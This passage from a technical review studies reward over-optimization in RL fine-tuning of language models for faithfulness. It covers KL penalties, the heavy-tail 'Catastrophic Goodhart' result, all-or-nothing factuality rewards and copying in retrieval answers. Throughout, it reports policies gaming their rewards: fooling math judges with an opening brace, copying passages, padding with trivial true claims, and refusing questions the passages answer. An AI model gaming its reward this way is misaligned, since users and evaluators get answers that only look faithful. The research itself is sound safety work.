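3. Raising one reward also affects the other, so they fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both. Its highest point, leaving out regions with little data, was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

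The most successful training method then kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at these targets. In simplified form, it maximized

$$-\text{KL} + w_M(\text{METEOR}-0.23) + w_I(\text{intent}-0.48)$$

The weights *w* change during training. Each weight rises while its reward is below the target and falls while the reward is above it, and the weight can become negative. If average METEOR stays above 0.23 for long enough, its weight becomes negative and more overlap lowers the objective. This method achieved a higher evaluation score than training with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long.

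The search took ten runs of 8 to 10 hours each on one graphics processor, before the final training run. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so a rough guess was not enough. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the targets within a single run of about 20 hours. It performed well, but it still needed repeated evaluations and sometimes settled on targets that were not the best. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model, the researchers repeated the search several times, which took even more computation, and kept the most conservative stopping point.

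For faithfulness, the experiment's main weakness is its evaluation score, which averaged ROUGE-2, two versions of BLEU and three measures of length and variety. Moskovitz and colleagues chose this score because it showed the rise and fall they wanted to study, not because it matched human judgment. Their experiment shows that a limit can keep optimization of one automatic score from lowering another. To find the point at which a summarizer starts inventing details, developers would need people or a good checker to compare its outputs with the source throughout the search.

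The limit also applies to the policy's average score, not to each output, so a policy could meet the METEOR target exactly and still produce some near-copies of the reference with a wrong name. The limit removes the incentive to increase overall overlap, but it does not identify the outputs in which the overlap is misleading.

### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is cautious in a different way, since it discourages outputs that the starting model would rarely have written. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail completely. As before, the reward is the sum of true quality and error. The proof applies under these conditions:

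- The starting model's outputs have a finite average reward.
- Their rewards have a heavy upper tail, which means that very high rewards become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.
- The heavy tail comes from the error, while true quality has a light tail.

Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but their true quality is no better than at the start.

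Suppose the starting model exceeds any large reward *t* with probability 1/*t*³. It then produces an output with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. A new policy could write such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 10 or more, since 1% of 1,000 is 10, while the KL divergence would be only about

$$0.01\times\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\times\log 0.99 \approx 0.15$$

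If the policy instead wrote an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the gain would be at least as large. The divergence would be only 0.0003, compared with 1.2 for choosing the best of eight samples.

BLEU and ROUGE do not meet the conditions because they can't exceed 1 and so have no heavy tail. CIDEr-D, which can't exceed 10, and the logarithmic entailment reward in the previous section, which can't exceed zero, have no heavy upper tail either. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the rise in the average to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a gain of at most 0.1.

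But the KL penalty can still fail to prevent a fluent sentence with a wrong detail, because the sentence can be wrong without having an extreme score or being unusual for the policy. The football caption beats "a man is playing a sport" by only 0.16 on BLEU, and the policy may already write "football" often.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without bound. This result does not apply to overlap scores, because they have a maximum and their errors depend on quality. A near-copy gets undeserved credit precisely when one of its details is wrong.

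It matters a great deal whether errors in the reward are independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and only outputs within one standard deviation of the average have errors, which are equally likely to raise or lower the score. If those errors can be large enough, the very highest scores go almost entirely to these middling outputs. Kwa and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that unbiased errors are not enough to make optimization safe. They also examined two learned reward models and found mostly light tails. They think Gao, Schulman and Hilton nevertheless saw quality fall with enough optimization because error and quality were not independent.

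### Credit only for answers without detected errors

An all-or-nothing reward gives an output no credit if it contains a single detected error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used one to reduce false statements in answers to general questions. The researchers stored up to ten relevant web pages for each training question. A program retrieved the passages most similar to the model's answer, and a language model with 32 billion parameters checked the answer for contradictions with those passages. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with a KL penalty.

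A graded reward instead measures the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. An answer with nine supported claims and one false claim scores 0.9 on the graded reward and 0 on the all-or-nothing reward. Adding a doubtful claim raises the expected graded reward if the claim is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim, but it can never raise the all-or-nothing reward.

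For a short question, "I don't know" gets the same all-or-nothing reward as the right answer, so guessing matches it in expected reward only when the guess is certain to be right. Without the KL penalty, a policy could earn full reward by never answering. The penalty favours keeping answers that are probably right, because replacing them with "I don't know" would change the policy a lot for little gain in reward.

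Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on PopQA, which has short questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model could answer "I don't know" in both.

| Measure | Before | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
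| Unsupported claims, wider range of topics | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| Quality of general answers (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other abilities | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions, so most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

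The graded reward made general answers worse because the policy learned to add true but irrelevant statements or to keep to safe generalities. The policy also exploited variants that scored the share of claims without contradictions or rated the whole answer from 0 to 10. However, the good results on other abilities are partly due to a stopping rule, since Chen and colleagues ended training if any of the ten test scores fell by more than 10%. The policy can exploit the all-or-nothing reward too. In a test with a weak KL penalty, it wrote very short answers that contained few errors and little information.

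The check's instructions also give full credit to an answer with information that is missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts it. An invented wedding would pass if the documents never mentioned one. This may be acceptable for general questions with ten web pages as evidence, but it would be a serious gap in summarization. Of the 39 unsupported summaries from the entailment-trained policy in the previous section, only five contradicted the article.

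A stricter version requires support for every claim. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave full credit only if a language model found all of an answer's claims in the reference material, and deducted a little for bad formatting and lack of detail. They used no KL penalty. On questions about a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

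Making fewer claims probably accounts for a good part of that gain. After training, 93.1% of claims were supported. If errors were independent, an answer with 4.2 claims would be fully supported 74% of the time, compared with 54% for an answer with 8.5. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to restore the lost detail by rewarding answers for making as many claims as the original model did. The answers became longer but less accurate. When they instead asked a judge to compare how informative the new and old answers were, the number of claims hardly rose, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers.

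They also found little difference between all-or-nothing and graded rewards. The graded reward was slightly better for the accuracy of individual claims, and its advantage was smaller for whole answers. This casts some doubt on whether the large difference Chen and colleagues found holds generally, although the two groups used different checks and training settings.

For short questions, Wang, Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model is more than 10% confident, not only when it is certain. Even so, wrong answers from Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while correct ones fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The caution did not always carry over to new instructions. In one experiment, only half of the training prompts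 told the model to say when it didn't know. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model never recognized an unanswerable question.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will exploit

An all-or-nothing reward also gives full credit whenever the judge wrongly accepts an answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict before training which of a judge's mistakes a policy would exploit. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, solved mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a language model that compared its answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that is only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

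A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. The prediction therefore multiplies two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy produces the pattern}\times\text{how often the judge wrongly accepts it}$$

If 4% of outputs show a pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 0.024. With 256 outputs per training step, the pattern is rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but that appears in only one of every 10,000 outputs is rewarded about once every 39 steps.

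Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns. The original policy almost never produced them, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data in which the patterns replaced some of the correct answers. In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the policy began to exploit a pattern. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in six of these runs, but it was the one the policy produced most often in only two.

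Further runs tested the product more directly. The researchers used only two patterns at a time, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates predicted different patterns. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six runs. In four of them, the judge accepted that pattern less often than the other, but the policy produced it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted trick earns a larger advantage when most of the honest attempts in its group fail. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

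$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers early in training, which gave an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

A policy can still exploit the judge after the predicted pattern is blocked. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern a policy had exploited first, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun without the rule. In some runs, a different pattern also replaced the first after the first had spread. Exposure doesn't predict these later changes because it describes the policy at the start of training.

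The patterns in this study are crude, and nobody has tested the method on fluent text with a wrong detail. The method might explain why small additions such as job titles survived training with an entailment reward. A summarizer often writes such additions and its checker often accepts them, whereas the summarizer may rarely reverse who did what to whom. But high exposure would not be enough for such an error to spread, because in GRPO a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's other outputs. The entailment checker in the previous section accepted 64% of summaries before reward training. With a similar checker under GRPO, a kind of invention that it accepted half the time would tend to become rarer, while one that it accepted 90% of the time could spread.

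## Answers from retrieved documents: copying earns the reward

Many search engines and assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from passages retrieved from documents. The passages are the source, and the model can read them as it writes. An obvious reward for faithfulness is the share of the answer's sentences that an entailment checker finds supported by the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models on this reward in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. The models increased their reward mostly by copying sentences, writing less or making statements too trivial to be wrong.

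### Why copying pays

For an answer *y* of *n* sentences, the reward is

$$R(y)=\frac{\text{sentences of } y \text{ that the passages support}}{n}$$

A sentence counts as supported if the checker gives it a probability of at least 0.5. Pham and colleagues call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and *authored* otherwise.

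Suppose an answer has *n*_c copied sentences and *n*_a authored ones. Let *s*_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, *s*_a the share of the authored ones, and ρ = *n*_c/*n* the share of all sentences that are copied. The checker then accepts *n*_c*s*_c + *n*_a*s*_a sentences in total. Dividing by *n* turns this into an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of sentence is:

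$$R=(1-\rho)\,s_a+\rho\,s_c$$

Collecting the terms that contain ρ gives

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model earns more reward, on average, each time it replaces one of its own sentences with a copied one.

Pham and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen3.5-9B before any reward training. On ASQA, a collection of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones, so *s*_a = 0.847 and *s*_c = 0.958. If two of ten sentences are copied, the expected reward is 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.869. If eight are copied, it rises to 0.936, even though the authored sentences are no more reliable.

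The gap partly reflects a real difference in accuracy. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. But the checker also accepted authored sentences more often when their wording was close to the source. On ASQA and RAGTruth, it accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a sentence in the passages and 74.8% of the third that resembled one least. Close rewordings may be more accurate, or the checker may be counting shared words as evidence of support, as the checkers tested by McCoy and colleagues did.

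Overlap rewards create the opposite incentive. A captioning policy has no access to the reference, so it has to guess the sport, and it loses little reward if the guess is wrong. A policy that answers from passages has the text that the checker will use, so it can copy it. A sentence the policy writes itself scores 1 if it is supported and 0 if it is not, while a copied sentence scores 0.958 on average. By the earlier formula for guessing, writing a new sentence has the higher expected reward only if the probability that the checker will accept it is above 95.8%. A policy trained on overlap matches the reference but may depart from the source, whereas one trained on support matches the source but may say very little.

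### What the trained models wrote

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the support reward with GRPO, first without a KL penalty and then with one. In a further run, they added a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Trivial sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
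| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the output. An answer counts as a refusal if every sentence in it declines to answer. The column for trivial sentences gives the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would also accept if given only the question.

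Without penalties, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of answers with no authored sentence rose from 15% to 81%. Exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so the answers contained far fewer of the facts the questions asked for. A second checker, not used in training, accepted 96.1% of the remaining authored sentences, up from 82.5%, but a model can raise that figure by writing only its safest sentences.

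Llama-3.1-8B raised the same reward in a different way. Its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." If someone asks who wrote a song, the question implies that there is a song, so such a sentence contains nothing for the checker to reject. The average reward reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

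### Penalties that led to refusals

The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying close to its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and a larger share of its sentences were trivial. The starting model already refused some questions and wrote some trivial sentences, so doing more of either need not raise the KL penalty much.

The copy penalty subtracts λ*c* from the reward, where *c* is the share of copied words in the answer. Pham and colleagues wanted a copied sentence to earn no more than an authored one, so they set λ to the average difference between *s*_c and *s*_a on the training questions, which was 0.071 for this model. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now refused 64.5% of the questions.

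The reward helps explain this, because a one-sentence refusal copies nothing and earns the full reward of 1 if the checker accepts it, while an answer made up of authored sentences earns about 0.85 on average. The other 35.5% of answers can have contributed at most 35.5 points to the average reward of 92.0, so the refusals must have averaged at least 0.88, which means the checker accepted most of them. Many of the refusals were also unjustified. Across all the models and collections of questions in the study, the models with the copy penalty refused 3,821 times, and a language model acting as judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of those cases.

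Pham and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of existing answers to make the better one more probable. When the better answer was the one with more supported sentences, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 53.4%. It still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in every pair copied almost equally.

### Credit for authored sentences only

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage. For example, two answers might each contain two supported sentences that the model wrote itself. The first answer also has a copied sentence and gets a reward of 1, while the second also has an unsupported sentence and gets 2/3. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the copied sentence more probable and the second answer's two supported sentences less probable. The second answer would also have received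 the full reward without its unsupported sentence.

In samples from the four starting models, GRPO's advantage hardly distinguished copied sentences from authored ones that were supported and not trivial. Among sentences whose answers had a nonzero advantage, the update would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of those authored sentences more probable.

The proposed repair, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison:

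1. The policy samples eight answers to a question.
2. Every copied sentence gets a credit of zero.
3. Every trivial sentence also gets zero. To find these, the checker reads the question in place of the passages and tests whether the question alone supports the sentence.
4. Each remaining sentence gets a credit that depends on *p*, the checker's probability that the passages support it.
5. The method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the credits of all sentences in all eight answers. The advantage of a sentence with credit *r* is (*r* − μ)/σ, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
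6. Each word takes the advantage of its own sentence. The rest of GRPO stays the same, including the KL penalty.

The credit in the fourth step is

$$\phi(p)=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\log p}{\log 0.5}\right)$$

A sentence earns nothing if the checker gives it a probability of 0.5 or less, 0.58 at a probability of 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9, and full credit at 1. A sentence that the checker barely accepts therefore earns much less than one it gives a probability near 1.

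If the checker is certain about the four good sentences in the example, each earns a credit of 1 and the other two sentences earn 0. The mean credit is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each good sentence has an advantage of +0.71, whichever answer it belongs to, and the copied and unsupported sentences each have −1.41. A sentence that fails any of the tests always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative as long as some other sentence earns credit. A refusal earns nothing if the checker finds it unsupported or trivial.

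### Results with other judges and with people

Pham and colleagues trained four models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two collections and on three others not used in training, which makes 20 combinations of model and collection. The main judge of errors was Gemma-4-31B, a language model from a different family than the checker used in training. A separate small checker counted the supported authored sentences. The table gives averages over the five collections for two of the models.

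| Model | Training | Errors among authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Starting model | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Support reward, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
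| Llama-3.1-8B | Starting model | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Support reward, KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL and copy penalties | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

ASC lowered the error rate and raised the number of supported authored sentences in all 20 combinations. In the median case, errors fell by 38% and supported authored sentences rose by 46%. However, Qwen3.5-9B made fewer errors with the copy penalty than with ASC, because it refused most questions.

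The error rates look lower than they should because the judge counted a sentence as an error only when it rejected the sentence outright. On ELI5, a collection of questions that ask for plain explanations, the judge found errors in 6.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences before training and 3.4% after ASC. The separate checker rejected 29% before and 21% after. Both rates fell, but they give very different estimates of how many unsupported sentences remain.

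Two annotators then checked sentences from Llama-3.1-8B without knowing which version had written them. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from the starting model and one from the ASC version. They found something that the passages did not support in 33.2% of the starting model's sentences and 24.8% of the ASC version's (*p* = 0.01). This is good evidence that ASC made the sentences more faithful.

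The evidence that people prefer ASC's answers overall is weaker. In 75 comparisons across the four models, the annotators chose the ASC answer 22 times and the starting model's 12 times, and had no clear preference in the other 41. A two-sided sign test on the 34 decided pairs gives a *p*-value of about 0.12. Two language models that judged a much larger set of pairs rated the ASC answers about equal to the starting model's, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Answers from models trained on the support reward with a KL penalty had win rates of only 43.6% and 43.4%. ASC therefore seems to avoid the usual loss of quality without making answers clearly better overall.

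Both tests in the credit matter. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test for Qwen3.5-9B, the share of copied words rose to 33.3%, higher than before training. When they removed the test for trivial sentences, the error rate on expert-written questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

### When a quotation is the best answer

ASC gives no credit for a quotation, even if it is exactly what the reader needs. One test question asked about the tax on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, "California does not tax California Lottery winnings" but does tax winnings from other jurisdictions. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B shortened the first part to "California does not tax lottery winnings", which the judge marked as unsupported because it drops the restriction to the state's own lottery. Repeating the original wording would have avoided the mistake, but ASC gives no credit for either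 the accurate quotation or the inaccurate rewording.

The ASC version of the model found a rewording that the judge accepted. Rewording a legal definition or the dose of a medicine could do more harm, and a reader may want the original text anyway.

Pham and colleagues suggest using the ordinary support reward where people prefer quotations. Their results make this doubtful, because the model that copied most also gave 14-word answers with fewer of the expected facts. The reward encourages quotations but doesn't check that they answer the question. Pham and colleagues also prompted the models to answer in their own words, so copying was a clearer fault in these experiments than it would be without that instruction.

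*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains a model to copy more. It first uses prompts that produce answers with many copied fragments, then trains the model to prefer such answers. With only 365 training examples, this improved results by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, which tests whether answers follow the supplied text. The paper treats copied text as evidence of faithfulness that needs no further checking.

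Both papers rest on the observation that copied text is rarely unsupported, but they differ in what the model is meant to do. If one passage states the answer, a quotation is accurate and easy to verify. If the model has to combine several passages or explain something in simpler terms, it has to write its own sentences, and a score earned by copying is weak evidence that those sentences will be faithful.

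ASC also discourages justified refusals. The starting models refused 575 times, and the judge found that the passages did not answer the question in 85.4% of those cases. After ASC training, the models answered most of these questions. The judge usually preferred the original refusals, giving the ASC answers a win rate of 32.3%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for refusing when the passages lack the answer, but did not test this.

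The copy test is also limited because it looks only for matching runs of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. The models do not seem to have learned to copy text with a few words changed, because in 17 of the 20 combinations they wrote fewer near-copies after training than before.

### True statements that miss the question

A policy can also earn credit for support with true statements that have little to do with the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met this problem when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer general questions. They gave the model no passages. During training, a faster version of VeriScore checked each answer's claims against web search results. Their reward has three parts:

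$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that the search results support. The first part measures precision and the second rewards detail. The third part rewards relevance and general quality through *B*, which is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model and 0 otherwise.

In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The precision score is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, so an answer with only one claim, which is supported, scores 1/2. Adding 19 true claims about immigration law raises the score to 20/21, or about 0.95. The extra one in the denominator prevents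 division by zero, but it also makes the precision part reward extra true claims even when the detail part is switched off.

The researchers trained versions of the model with different combinations of the three parts. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate comes from GPT-4o, which compared each version's answers with the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
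|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the reward for detail to the one for precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers lowest. They contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the reward for relevance brought the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. The problem partly returned when detail was given a larger weight.

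No human checked these answers, and an independent attempt has not yet reproduced the result. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained the same starting model with this method. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters, so their result doesn't show that the full method fails.

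In their analysis of the reward, the average rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, even with the relevance part included, because that part had little influence on the total. Such claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. But the figure reached 46% for other methods that gave long answers, so training on this reward may not have made padding more common. The language model that judged relevance also labelled too many claims as irrelevant. When two of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with only 55% of these labels.

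### Rewarding what an answer should cover

A general judgment of relevance doesn't identify which information an answer is missing. So in *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each training question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Two language models independently drafted each checklist, using the supplied document where there was one, and a third merged the drafts. The combined reward weighted support and checklist coverage equally, with support scored as all-or-nothing.

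The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers questions about a supplied document. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of the checklist | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.7% | 64.5% | 9.7 |
| Support | 85.5% | 45.6% | 4.6 |
| Coverage | 27.1% | 87.8% | 28.5 |
| Support and coverage | 63.7% | 75.0% | 14.0 |

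The support reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it also halved the number of factual sentences. If errors were independent and each sentence were as reliable as before, the shorter length alone would have raised that share from 46% to about 69%. So more than half of the gain could have come from having fewer factual sentences. When the researchers trained another model with the same reward, its answers shortened so sharply within a few steps that the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

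The combined reward improved both support and coverage over the starting model, but its gain in fully supported answers was about half that of the support reward. The rise in coverage partly reflects training on the measure, because the test used the same kind of checklist as the training. Even so, the model could include more of what a question called for and still make unsupported statements less often.

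*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a model that answered from memory. Its factual reward came from a second model trained to estimate whether a claim was true. Without a checklist, this reward raised precision on one set of questions from 43.5% to 72.4% but lowered recall of the expected facts from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other sets, the resulting model won only 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons with the starting model.

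They then added a checklist of facts that the starting model had stated in repeated attempts and that Wikipedia supported. Recall recovered to 68.1%, while precision was 55.2%, still well above its starting value. The win rates rose to 94.6% and 65.5%. Because the checklist contained only facts the starting model could already produce, the policy could cover more of it without guessing.
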